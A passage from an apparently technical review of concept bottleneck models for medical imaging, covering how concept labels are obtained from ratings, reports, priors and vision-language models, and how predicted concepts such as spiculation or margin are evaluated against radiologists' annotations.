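| 3 | 0.902 | 84.3% | 0.863 | 76.0% |
| 5 | 0.901 | 82.7% | 0.869 | 78.0% |

They conclude that the best number of extra concepts is generally the number of diagnostic classes, which is two here. The evidence is weak. On the nodules, the AUROCs differ by at most 0.004, while their standard deviation across test folds is about 0.01. On the breast images, the standard deviations are 0.03 to 0.06, and accuracy was highest with no extra concepts. There was also little gap with a standard network to close, since its AUROCs were 0.902 and 0.870.

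The extra concepts had a clearer effect on the known ones. With two extra concepts, the RMSE of the known concepts on the nodules fell from 0.237 to 0.189, on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because joint training could improve the diagnosis by adjusting the extra scores instead of distorting the known ones.

The radiologist sees the new scores as "C1" and "C2". Wang and colleagues leave finding out what they mean to future work. Until someone does, the scores are a side channel that can carry very little information. Having only two is an advantage over a large set of unnamed features, because a linear f shows exactly how much each diagnosis depends on C1 and C2, even if nobody knows what they measure.

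### Adding radiomics measurements

Brocki and Chung fill the gaps with radiomics, which are measurements that a program calculates from an image using fixed formulas. Their model, ConRad, uses 107 of them: 18 statistics of brightness, 14 descriptions of shape (such as volume and elongation), and 75 measures of texture. The program needs an outline of the nodule, which Brocki and Chung took from LIDC-IDRI. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 predicts the eight concepts, which are diameter and seven of the characteristics the readers rated. Its training targets are the readers' average ratings, including the meaningless average of the calcification codes.

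Nobody could follow more than a hundred contributions to one diagnosis, so Brocki and Chung applied the Lasso, which adds a penalty to the loss of a linear predictor:

L_y + μ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

Each w is the weight of one measurement or concept, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight stays nonzero only if it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty, and the rest become exactly zero. The Lasso kept 12 of 114 inputs, five of them concepts and seven radiomics measurements. Accuracy was 89.6% with these 12 and 89.2% with all of them. A standard network reached 89.1%, which means it classified about four fewer nodules correctly than the 12-input version. The comparison slightly favors ConRad, because Brocki and Chung chose μ using the whole dataset, including the nodules they later tested on.

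Anyone with the same scan and outline can recalculate radiomics measurements, unlike the learned features of the appendicitis network. But many of these measurements are not concepts, because a radiologist can't check a texture statistic by looking at the scan. Brocki and Chung acknowledge that such abstract measurements may mean little to clinicians.

They also added internal features from the standard network to test whether the concepts and measurements had missed anything. Accuracy fell for four of the five diagnosis predictors, so those features seem to contain little that was both new and useful. This suggests that ConRad's inputs are nearly complete, but only for predicting the readers' median malignancy rating in nodules they did not consider indeterminate. The same readers also rated the concepts, so a test against biopsy results could well reveal gaps that this one cannot.

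## Learning concepts from reports, pretrained models and few labels

To train a CBM in the usual way, developers need a label for every concept on every training image. The knee dataset used by Koh and colleagues has ten concept labels for each of 36,369 knees, or about 364,000 labels. A hospital's records often contain the diagnosis, but a radiologist has to go back to each image to grade its bone spurs or spicules. Labeling the concepts is therefore usually the most expensive part of building a CBM.

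Developers have tried to avoid most of this work by taking concepts from written reports, labelling only a small share of the images, or using pretrained models that match images with text. The radiologist then writes a list of phrases or checks a sample of labels instead of grading thousands of images. As a result, the network learns mostly from labels that nobody has checked against the images.

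### Turning chest X-ray reports into concepts

In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) took concept labels from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and their reports. A radiologist read a sample of reports for each of six diagnostic labels, highlighted the phrases that mattered for the diagnosis, and grouped those with similar meanings into 17 concepts, such as "mass" and "enlarged heart". Listing the concepts took about 20 minutes. A program then searched 35,893 reports for the phrases, skipped negative mentions such as "no nodule", and marked each concept as present or absent.

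Their network, XpertXAI, is an independently trained CBM with a decision tree as its diagnosis predictor. It shows the two highest-scoring concepts as its explanation. A radiologist rated these explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 of them from patients with lung cancer, and judged them fully relevant for all the healthy patients and most of those with cancer. Most heat maps for the same X-rays got the lowest rating.

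The rating shows that the concepts suited the X-rays, but not that the tree used them. XpertXAI picks the two concepts by their scores, regardless of how the tree reached its diagnosis. It could list "mass" and "opacities" even if the tree made the diagnosis by checking the score for "irregular hilum" (the hilum is where the airways and vessels enter the lung).

Rafferty and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.866 for the diagnosis, against 0.740 for a standard network. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found), and cannot exceed the midpoint between them. The standard network's precision is 0.555 and its recall is 0.731, so its F1 should be at most 0.643. The three figures therefore cannot all be averages of the same kind, which leaves the size of the improvement uncertain.

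### Diseases that cause findings

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, replaced the tree with a model that runs from disease to finding. Their new network, XpertCausal, has 11 concepts and learned from a set of 40,083 X-rays and reports. A radiologist filled in a table stating whether each disease has a strong link, a weak link or no link to each finding. These are five of its rows:

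| Finding | Strong link | Weak link |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Cardiac failure | – |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus) | Pneumonia | – |
| Opacities | – | Suspected malignancy, pneumonia, cardiac failure |
| Absent lung markings | Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) |
| Pleural disease | Pleural effusion | The other four diseases |

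XpertCausal turns these links into probabilities with a noisy-OR, in which any one disease can be enough to produce a finding:

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − link₁) × (1 − link₂) × …

The formula has one link for each of the patient's diseases. A link is the probability that the disease produces the finding by itself, and the leak is the probability that the finding appears without any of the diseases. The finding is absent only if the leak and every disease fail to produce it, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of failure. Training starts from the radiologist's table and adjusts the links to fit the data, but a disease-finding pair with no link in the table stays at zero.

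To make a diagnosis, XpertCausal reverses the formula using Bayes' rule. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, its link to a finding is 0.8, and the leak is 0.05. The finding appears in 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 81% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it. If the finding is present, the probability of disease is

(0.1 × 0.81) / (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

If the finding is absent, the probability falls to 0.02.

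Competing diseases also affect each other's probabilities. Suppose a second disease is equally common, occurs independently and has the same link to the finding. The finding now raises the probability of the first disease only to 0.42, because either disease could have caused it. If other evidence proves that the patient has the second disease, the probability of the first drops to 0.12. A linear diagnosis predictor with a separate score for each disease can't make this adjustment. XpertCausal weighs every combination of diseases against the predicted probabilities of all 11 findings.

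Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertCausal with a version that learned all the links from data, with XpertXAI, and with a standard network:

| Network | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.008 |
| Learned links | 0.763 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.025 |
| Standard network | 0.683 | 0.038 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the disease was present. The first three networks share one concept predictor, so the differences between them come from the diagnosis stage. XpertXAI may have been at a disadvantage on AUROC because a decision tree trained on yes/no values outputs only a few distinct probabilities, which leaves many patients tied.

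The standard network looks like a weak baseline. The same architecture reached an AUROC of 0.842 for pleural disease and 0.865 for an enlarged heart when trained on the concepts, and these two findings are close to two of the diagnoses. The disease labels also come from phrases in the same reports as the concepts, so a radiologist's wording can link a concept to a disease even if the image does not.

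The version with learned links gave pneumothorax a link of 0.46 to the concept "unremarkable", perhaps because a report can call the heart unremarkable while describing a collapsed lung. The radiologist's table prevents such links. However, one radiologist produced both the concepts and the table, so the version that uses the table cannot include a link that this person overlooked.

XpertCausal explains a diagnosis by listing the findings that contributed most to it. It measures each finding's contribution as the logarithm of its probability with the disease divided by its probability without it, which is ln(0.81 / 0.05) = 2.8 in the example above. For an X-ray whose report described a "hilar mass", XpertCausal listed "mass" and "irregular hilum or mediastinum", while XpertXAI listed "mass" and "opacities". Because XpertCausal's ranking comes from the same formula as its diagnosis, it describes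 the network's calculation better than XpertXAI's does.

A hospital would need to adjust the starting probabilities before using the network, because XpertCausal estimates how common each disease is from data that Rafferty and colleagues balanced by removing many healthy X-rays. If 2% of a hospital's patients had the disease in the example, the finding would raise the probability of that disease to 0.25 instead of 0.64.

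### Findings that reports leave out

The phrase lists assume that a finding missing from the report is also missing from the image. Radiologists write reports to answer a clinical question and often leave out findings that are normal, already known or unimportant for that question. *CLEAR* (2025), which presents a method for evaluating reports, notes that "unmentioned" therefore overlaps heavily with "negative" in the labels for MIMIC-CXR.

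Reports also omit abnormal findings. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), radiologists re-read X-rays from CheXpert, another public collection. The original reports omitted an enlarged heart in 43.8% of the cases where at least one of two radiologists saw it. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels from the images with labels from the reports for 12 conditions. Of 794 positive labels from the images, 59% were negative in the reports. Of 618 positive labels from the reports, 40% were negative in the images, possibly because the reporting radiologist also knew the patient's history.

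Radiologists are more likely to omit a finding from a report when it is mild or when a more urgent problem overshadows it. A network trained on these reports therefore learns to predict whether a radiologist would mention the finding, rather than whether it is present. Random omissions would do limited harm. If reports mentioned a random 60% of enlarged hearts, the network would give a clearly enlarged heart a score of about 0.6 instead of 1, but it would still rank it above a normal one.

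The program that extracts labels from the reports can also make mistakes. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts checked the public labels of 120 MIMIC-CXR images. One disagreed with 58 of them and the other with 49. At least one expert disagreed on 71 images, and in 61 cases the original report supported the expert, so the error came from the extraction.

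Large language models extract findings more reliably. In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026), a physician checked 709 findings extracted from chest CT reports and judged 92.2% correct. The extraction captured 97.9% of the findings stated in the sample. However, even perfect extraction cannot recover findings that the radiologist left out of the report.

One solution is to treat unmentioned findings as unknown. *RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 19 concepts from the reports of 203,602 chest X-ray examinations in Munich. Three radiology residents corrected the model's output for 200 reports, and its median F1 score against their corrections was 0.89. If a report doesn't mention a finding, training skips that concept for that image. However, selected findings can count as absent if the report describes more than 65% of the others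 in the same section.

This avoids many false negatives but leaves few labels for some concepts. Training had to skip fibrosis (scarring) for 95% of examinations and emphysema (destroyed air spaces) for 92%. The AUROC was about 0.79 for both, compared with 0.992 for pacemakers, which stand out on an X-ray and which reports describe in standard phrases.

### Labelling a small share of the patients

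Where no suitable reports exist, developers can label the concepts for a few patients and, for the rest, use priors, which are estimates of how common each concept is among benign and malignant cases. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) tested this on breast masses, breast calcifications and lung nodules from LIDC-IDRI. All patients had a diagnosis label, but at most 20% had concept labels in the main experiments.

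The priors enter the training in two ways. One is an extra loss that compares the average concept score of the unlabelled patients with the expected frequency. Deng and colleagues found spiculation in 70% of malignant nodules, so with their data as the prior, this loss would be smallest when a batch of unlabelled malignant nodules had an average spiculation score of 0.7. The loss doesn't depend on which of the nodules get the high scores.

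The priors also set the starting weights of the linear diagnosis predictor. For each concept,

starting weight = ln(odds of cancer if present) − ln(odds of cancer if absent)

For spiculation, the data of Deng and colleagues give a starting weight of about 1.7. These are the mean AUROCs for the concepts, averaged over experiments with labels for 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of patients:

| Images | Ordinary CBM | Priors from general radiology knowledge | Priors from the training patients |
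|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.585 | 0.681 | 0.716 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.615 | 0.726 | 0.757 |
| Lung nodules | 0.547 | 0.626 | 0.629 |

The last column overstates how many labels are saved, because its priors came from the concept labels of all the training patients. A radiologist would still have had to label every patient, unless suitable statistics were available from earlier work. Priors from general knowledge need no such labels and gave most of the improvement.

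Most of the benefit came from the starting weights. Without them, the mean AUROC for breast masses fell from 0.716 to 0.653, while removing the extra loss changed it by only 0.003. Ma and Gilhuijs think the starting weights stabilise the connection between concepts and diagnosis.

Part of the gain may arise because the network is mainly detecting cancer rather than the concept itself. If spiculation starts with a positive weight and has no labels, the diagnosis loss raises the spiculation score for every malignant nodule, spiculated or not. In Deng and colleagues' data, a spiculation score that copied the true diagnosis would have an AUROC of 0.70 for spiculation.

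With concept labels for 10% of patients, the AUROC for malignancy was 0.825 for masses, 0.767 for calcifications and 0.764 for nodules. Replacing wrong concept predictions with the true labels raised it to 0.836, 0.801 and 0.903. For nodules, poor concept predictions were evidently the main problem, although the same readers provided both the concept labels and the malignancy ratings.

### Good diagnoses with poor concepts

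Lu, Yin and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of diagnosis labels as well, in *Reducing Annotation Need in Self-Explanatory Models for Lung Nodule Diagnosis*. They first trained a network on LIDC-IDRI images without any labels. Two copies of the network received different crops of the same nodule, and one learned to predict the other's output, which favors features that the crops share. The researchers then froze the network and trained small linear models to predict the concepts and malignancy from its features.

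Malignancy accuracy was 86.1% with labels for 1% of the training samples, and 88.3% with all the labels. A standard network's accuracy fell from 86.7% with all the labels to 74.4% with 1%. Accuracy on the concepts was between 89.7% and 96.5% with 1% of the labels, under the same lenient rule as for X-Caps, which counts a prediction within one grade as correct.

Lu and colleagues compared their network with WeakSup, an earlier one that learned from malignancy labels for every nodule and concept labels for only some:

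| Share of nodules with concept labels | Malignancy | Spiculation | Margin | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 82.4% | 38.7% | 58.5% | 51.2% |
| One in four | 89.1% | 81.4% | 79.6% | 82.2% |

With fewer concept labels, WeakSup still diagnosed most nodules correctly, but Lu and colleagues found that its concept predictions, the findings a radiologist would see beside the diagnosis, were no better than random guesses.

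Lu and colleagues' network predicts the concepts much better, but its diagnosis need not depend on them either, because a side channel carries the image features to its malignancy predictor.

### From text similarity to a concept score

A vision-language model can score an image for a concept using the concept's name. It has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another that does the same for text. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP.

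To score spiculation, a developer writes two phrases, such as "spiculated nodule" and "smooth nodule", and measures how similar the image's embedding is to each. If the similarities are s₁ and s₂, the score is

P(spiculated) = e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ))

The temperature τ controls how much a difference in similarity affects the score. With similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, the score is 84% if τ is 0.03 and 51% if τ is 1. The AUROC is the same in both cases. A radiologist should not read the score as the chance that the nodule is spiculated unless someone has checked it against labelled scans.

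*Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* (Zhuang, Tabatabaei and colleagues, 2025) adapted CLIP to lung nodules. Radiologists had described 19 features of 1,261 nodules from a screening trial, and LIDC-IDRI provided ratings for 2,625 more lesions. A language model turned each nodule's features into a short report, leaving out missing values. Zhuang and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP to match the reports with slices through the nodules and to predict lung cancer within a year.

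The AUROC on the test nodules was 0.807 for margin, 0.812 for density and 0.840 for contact with the lung's lining, but only 0.670 for shape. For necrosis (dead tissue) it was 0.112, far below chance, though only 0.4% of the test nodules, probably a single nodule, had necrosis. Zhuang and colleagues call these predictions "zero-shot", meaning that the model had no specific training for the task. But it had learned from text describing the same features, so radiologists had already done the labelling.

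Learning with the descriptions raised the image network's mean AUROC for cancer from 0.812 to 0.889. A simple equation using the radiologists' own features reached 0.888. Because the outcome was a later cancer diagnosis rather than a reader's suspicion, these results are better evidence than LIDC-IDRI can provide that such concepts are informative about the disease. But as in a plain multi-task network, the diagnosis does not use the predicted concept scores.

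Results are much worse when models have no descriptions of individual lesions to learn from. Ma and Gilhuijs tested two vision-language models that had learned from mammography and chest CT reports. The models' AUROCs for concepts such as margin and spiculation were around 0.50, the same as guessing.

These models do better on findings that affect a large part of the scan. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, trained one on CT scans and reports from 38,317 patients. Its AUROC averaged 0.749 over 18 chest findings and reached 0.86 for consolidation. The model's score for consolidation rose with the volume of affected lung (a correlation of 0.58), but its score for nodules hardly depended on their volume (0.17). Reports mention a nodule briefly among many other findings, so matching whole scans with whole reports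 teaches the model little about the nodule's details.

Matching images to reports one concept at a time reduces this problem. In RadPRISM, Drexel and colleagues gave each of the 19 concepts its own image embedding and compared it only with the part of the report about that concept. The mean AUROC was 0.868, compared with 0.717 for matching whole reports.

RadPRISM can also retrieve the most similar descriptions from its training reports, which give details such as the type of catheter or the extent of an effusion. Radiology residents judged these descriptions correct for 78% of findings when they could look at the top three. The concept predictions were right more often when they agreed with the retrieved text, so radiologists can use disagreement to decide which findings to check.

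### Report phrases as a vocabulary for CT

Wu and colleagues used report phrases to examine what a diagnosis predictor relies on. A language model listed every observation in the reports, which produced 376,194 distinct phrases. Their system, ACT, combines the phrases' text embeddings into one embedding of the scan, weighting each phrase by its similarity to the scan. From this embedding, a linear predictor computes the probability of each of 221 diagnoses taken from hospital records.

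The predictor's weights and the phrases are in the same space, so Wu and colleagues could rank the phrases by how closely they match the weights for each diagnosis. Only 97 different phrases ranked first across the 221 diagnoses. One phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Calcified arteries are more common in older patients, but they are not evidence of a urinary infection. For bronchiectasis (widened airways) and pneumonia, the top phrases did describe the disease or something closely related.

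Wu and colleagues then used rules to restrict 86 diagnoses to relevant phrases and trained new predictors. The mean AUROC was 0.751 with the restriction and 0.741 without it. They conclude that a predictor can use more suitable evidence without losing accuracy.

Restricting the phrases may exclude less information than it appears to. ACT computes all its similarities from an image embedding of 768 numbers, and the typical restricted list still has 1,744 phrases. That many similarities can be enough to reconstruct the whole embedding, including whatever reflects the patient's age. The result for hypovolaemia (low blood volume) is more convincing, because only 56 phrases remained and the AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.730. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking does not show which evidence determined the prediction for any individual patient.

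### Accurate diagnoses from meaningless concepts

Developers can also convert a trained network into a post-hoc CBM. They freeze the network, learn weighted sums of its features to serve as concept scores, and train a new diagnosis predictor on those scores. The concept labels can come from a separate set of images. In a label-free CBM, a vision-language model labels the training images instead. Some developers build CBMs for lung nodules by distilling them from large pretrained CT models.

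Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that accurate final predictions are weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. When they replaced the concepts with enough random weighted sums of the features, the network was nearly as accurate as with real concepts.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose a network describes a nodule with two features, a and b, and the "concepts" are 2a + b and a − b. Adding the two scores and dividing by 3 gives a, and substituting a into either score gives b. The diagnosis predictor can therefore recover the original features, whatever the concepts are called.

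To measure the problem, Schmalwasser and colleagues used drawings of shapes with known colours and textures. They compared a predictor trained on the network's concept scores with a fixed predictor that applied the true rule from concepts to classes:

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with trained predictor | Accuracy with true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of drawing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
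| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row, even when the concepts were badly wrong. Concept accuracy can also be misleading. Grounding DINO missed many of the concepts, but answering "absent" is usually right because each drawing has only a few of the possible properties.

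Random label errors did little harm because they cancelled out during training. The harmful errors depend on something else in the image, like a "boat" label wherever there is water. Omissions in radiology reports can cause such errors. If radiologists tend not to mention mild emphysema when there is a large tumour, a network can learn to lower its emphysema score whenever it detects a tumour.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check for when the concept labels come from other images. They train a classifier to distinguish those images from the new ones, and the more easily it does so, the less they trust the concepts. In their drawings, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual concept errors, and it needs no concept labels for the new images. But detecting systematic errors in a vision-language model's labels requires true labels, so radiologists would still have to annotate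 a sample of medical images.

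## Comparing predicted concepts with radiologists' annotations

A score such as "spiculated, 0.9" looks the same whether the network learned it from radiologists' ratings, report phrases or a vision-language model. Developers have to compare the score with radiologists' annotations of scans the network did not train on to find out whether it reflects the finding. Small choices in this comparison can make a concept predictor look better or worse than it is.

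### Preparing the test

All images of a patient should be in either the training set or the test set, not both. *Proto-Caps* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025) treats each slice of each reader's annotation as a separate sample. This produces 27,379 samples from about 4,300 annotations in LIDC-IDRI, or roughly six neighbouring slices per annotation, so the study splits the data by patient.

Splitting images by patient may not keep the training and test sets separate if the collection contains unnoticed copies. Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues searched a popular public collection of 780 breast ultrasound images for near-identical pictures, including zoomed and rotated ones. They found that 150 images had at least one copy and six appeared under both the benign and malignant labels, and they discarded 189 images. BI-RADS-Net and its successor used the same collection without removing copies,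 so their published accuracies may be too high.

Developers should also fix the reference standard in advance, including whose ratings count and how to combine them. The readers should not see the network's output, because a radiologist who has just read "spiculated, 0.9" is more likely to report spicules. They should not know the biopsy result either. When Zhong and colleagues needed BI-RADS descriptors for public ultrasound images, a radiologist described each mass without knowing whether it was malignant, and a senior colleague helped settle unclear cases. Developers who train a network on report labels can still test it on images that radiologists labelled themselves, as in the version of CheXpert that Gallée and colleagues use.

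Asking a radiologist to approve the network's output is a weaker test. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), one breast radiologist reviewed 20 cases and was shown the predicted concepts, the model's reasoning and its final category, but not the biopsy results. The sample is also very small, so even if a reviewer found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

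Results should be reported separately for each concept, because an average can hide large differences between them. The appendicitis network of Marcinkevičs and colleagues was good at recognising a visible appendix but no better than guessing on a thickened bowel wall. Rafferty and colleagues give only pooled figures for XpertXAI's 17 chest X-ray concepts. The network found 88% of the concepts in the reports, and 77% of the concepts it predicted were in the reports. Those figures could hide a complete failure on a rare concept.

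Finally, each result needs an interval that shows how much it could vary by chance. A common method, the bootstrap, draws patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the original size, and then recalculates the measure. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap has to draw whole patients rather than individual slices, because ten slices of one nodule contain much less information than ten nodules.

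### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the concept's scale:

| Output | Example | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a yes/no concept | Chance that calcium is present | AUROC | Ignores whether the threshold is right |
| Yes/no answer | Calcium present | Kappa, sensitivity and specificity | Kappa depends on how common the finding is |
| Unordered category | Pattern of calcium | Kappa, with a table of the errors | Treats all confusions as equally serious |
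| Ordered grade | Spiculation from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Depends on the choice of weights |
| Measurement or average grade | Diameter | RMSE and R² | R² depends on how varied the patients are |

The table omits plain accuracy because it is misleading for rare concepts. If 5 of 100 nodules have a cavity, a network that always predicts "no cavity" is right 95% of the time. Another network might find four of the five cavities but also produce six false positives, which lowers its accuracy to 93%. Kappa is 0 for the first network and 0.50 for the second, which ranks them correctly. Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues make the same criticism of BI-RADS-Net and its successor, which report only accuracy for a tumour's orientation although most tumours lie parallel to the skin. Estimates for rare concepts also have wide confidence intervals. Finding four of five cavities gives a sensitivity of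 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 99%.

For grades and measurements, R² compares the network's error with the spread of the readers' values:

R² = 1 − RMSE² / SD²

R² equals 1 − (RMSE/SD)², where SD is the standard deviation of the readers' values. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a network that predicts the average value for every patient. The knee networks of Koh and colleagues had a concept RMSE of about 0.53 SD, which corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.72. The same RMSE gives a lower R² when the readers' values vary less between patients. An RMSE of half a grade gives an R² of 0.75 if the SD is 1 grade and 0.31 if it is 0.6 grades.

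An ordinary correlation is less suitable because it ignores consistent errors. A network that rated every nodule one grade too high would still correlate perfectly with the readers. *Artificial intelligence-driven computer aided diagnosis system provides similar diagnosis value* compares a lung CT system with an expert panel on 570 people. It measures agreement on diameter with the concordance correlation coefficient, which penalises consistent errors, and reports a value of 0.809. But the system's average diameter was 9.4 mm and the panel's was 8.7 mm, and individual measurements differed by up to 5 mm. In the nodule equation of Deng and colleagues, a 5 mm increase in diameter can raise the probability of cancer from 50% to 61%.

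Agreement can be statistically significant without being strong. *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Comercially Available AI-CAD Solution* compares a commercial program's breast density categories with radiologists' in 2,182 mammography exams. It reports a "high degree of agreement" and a p-value below 0.001. That p-value shows only that the two sets of categories are associated, and with so many exams even a weak association can produce a low p-value. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.43 for the left breast.

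### The human ceiling

Readers disagree with one another, so even a perfect concept predictor could not match all of them. Agreement between readers is a realistic target, often called the human ceiling. To compare a network with this ceiling, researchers can treat one reader's annotations as the reference standard, measure how well the network and each of the other readers match them, and repeat this with every other reader as the reference.

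Here are invented kappas for a network and three readers:

| Reference standard | Calcification: other readers | Calcification: network | Lobulation: other readers | Lobulation: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Reader B | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Reader C | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The network's mean kappa is 0.50 for both calcification and lobulation. This is poor for calcification, since any radiologist would agree with a colleague far more closely, but for lobulation the network agrees with a radiologist as well as another radiologist does. A developer who reported only the network's kappas would hide this difference.

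"Ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a network can exceed it. If each reader's grade is the true grade plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.8, the RMSE between two readers is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or 1.13 grades. A network that always gave the true grade would have an RMSE of only 0.8 against each reader, while a network with an RMSE of 1.13 agrees with a reader only as well as another reader would. A network can also exceed the ceiling by learning a bias that all the readers share.

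When readers' agreement with the panel average is used as the ceiling for the network's performance, each reader should be compared with the average of the other readers' ratings. Including the reader's own rating would set the ceiling too high, because on a panel of four it makes up a quarter of the average, whereas the network's prediction is not part of the average at all.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn this approach into a formal test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They designed it for language models that replace human annotators, but the calculation works equally well for a concept predictor. The test requires at least three readers, and they suggest 50 to 100 examples.

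The test leaves out one reader at a time and compares both that reader and the network with the remaining readers. For example, four readers rate a nodule's spiculation as 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the network predicts 2. With the fourth reader left out, the network's RMSE from the other ratings is 0.58 and the omitted reader's is 2.38, so the network is closer. With the second reader left out, both have an RMSE of 1.29, and the tie counts in favour of both. Over all the nodules, this gives two shares. ρ_f is the share on which the network is at least as close as the reader, and ρ_h is the share on which the reader is at least as close as the network. A t-test then checks whether

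ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

Here ε is an allowance for the lower cost of automatic labels. The network passes if the inequality holds for at least half of the readers, after correcting for multiple tests. The allowance is reasonable for labelling a large dataset, but harder to defend for a finding that doctors will rely on. With ε at zero, the network must be significantly closer to the panel than the omitted reader is.

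*AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that this method requires researchers to know which annotator gave each label and to have at least 30 labelled items per annotator. LIDC-IDRI fails the first requirement because it does not identify its readers from one scan to the next. The alternative in *AltRA-Test* would suit LIDC-IDRI better, because it compares the model with a pool of annotators and does not need the same people to label many of the same items.

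### Breast descriptors and expert agreement

Many evaluations of concept networks use labels from a single reader or an average across readers, so they can't compare the model's agreement with radiologists to radiologists' agreement with each other. This is true of most of the knee concepts that Koh and colleagues evaluated.

Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues come closer with their breast ultrasound network. Their radiologist had more than 30 years of experience, and they kept 149 of the 749 nodules for testing. They took the human figures from earlier studies, averaging the kappas between experts and those for one expert reading the same images twice. They also include a published comparison of Samsung's commercial program S-Detect with a different radiologist:

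| Descriptor | Network and its radiologist | Two experts | One expert, read twice | S-Detect and a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Margin | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Orientation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Echo pattern | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Posterior features | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Halo around the mass | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.26 |

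The network's kappa is 0.58 for margin and 0.60 for orientation. The kappa for orientation only matches the agreement between two experts, while the kappa for margin is far above the experts' agreement on margin.

The comparison with two experts favours the network, because the same radiologist labelled the training and test nodules. The network could learn that radiologist's personal threshold for calling a margin "indistinct", which a second expert would not know. The fairer comparison is with one expert reading twice, where the network scores lower on every descriptor, though by only 0.01 for margin and halo. The human figures also come from different patients, in whom the findings may have been more or less common. Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues acknowledge that more radiologists would have been desirable.

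S-Detect was presumably not trained on annotations from the radiologist who tested it. Its kappas for margin, orientation and echo pattern are close to those between two experts, while its kappas for posterior features and halo are much lower. A new hospital would probably get results closer to these than to those in the first column.

Radiologists agree even less on overall BI-RADS categories, which further limits how closely a model can match their annotations. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, eight radiologists categorised 300 breast lesions, with a mean pairwise kappa of 0.234. In a separate test, the first-choice category from the study's system, IBUS, matched the reference 28.5% of the time on average. Most of the errors were between neighbouring categories, such as 4A and 4B, which radiologists also confuse, so a weighted kappa for both the system and the radiologists would have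 been more informative.

### Annotations from a second hospital

When a model is tested at another hospital, the patients and scanners are different, and usually so are the radiologists reading the images. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on IAIA-BL, a network for mammograms, in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*. They describe it as the first external validation of an inherently interpretable deep learning model for classifying lesions.

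IAIA-BL compares a breast mass with example masses from its training data and scores its margin as circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated. A logistic regression then computes the probability of cancer from these margin scores alone, so the network is a concept bottleneck with a single descriptor. One radiologist at Duke University labelled the margins in both the training set and the original test set. The new images came from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that sells mammography software:

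| Source of the test images | Images | AUROC for margin (95% interval) | AUROC for malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 78 | 0.95 (0.91 to 1.00) | 0.84 |
| Emory | 103 | 0.63 (0.51 to 0.75) | 0.74 |
| iCAD | 425 | 0.70 (0.65 to 0.75) | Uninformative |

The iCAD labels record only whether a margin is spiculated, and all but two of the iCAD masses were malignant. At Emory, the AUROC was 0.73 for spiculated margins, 0.66 for circumscribed ones and 0.50 for indistinct ones, which is no better than chance. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the images were independent, but many patients contributed more than one image.

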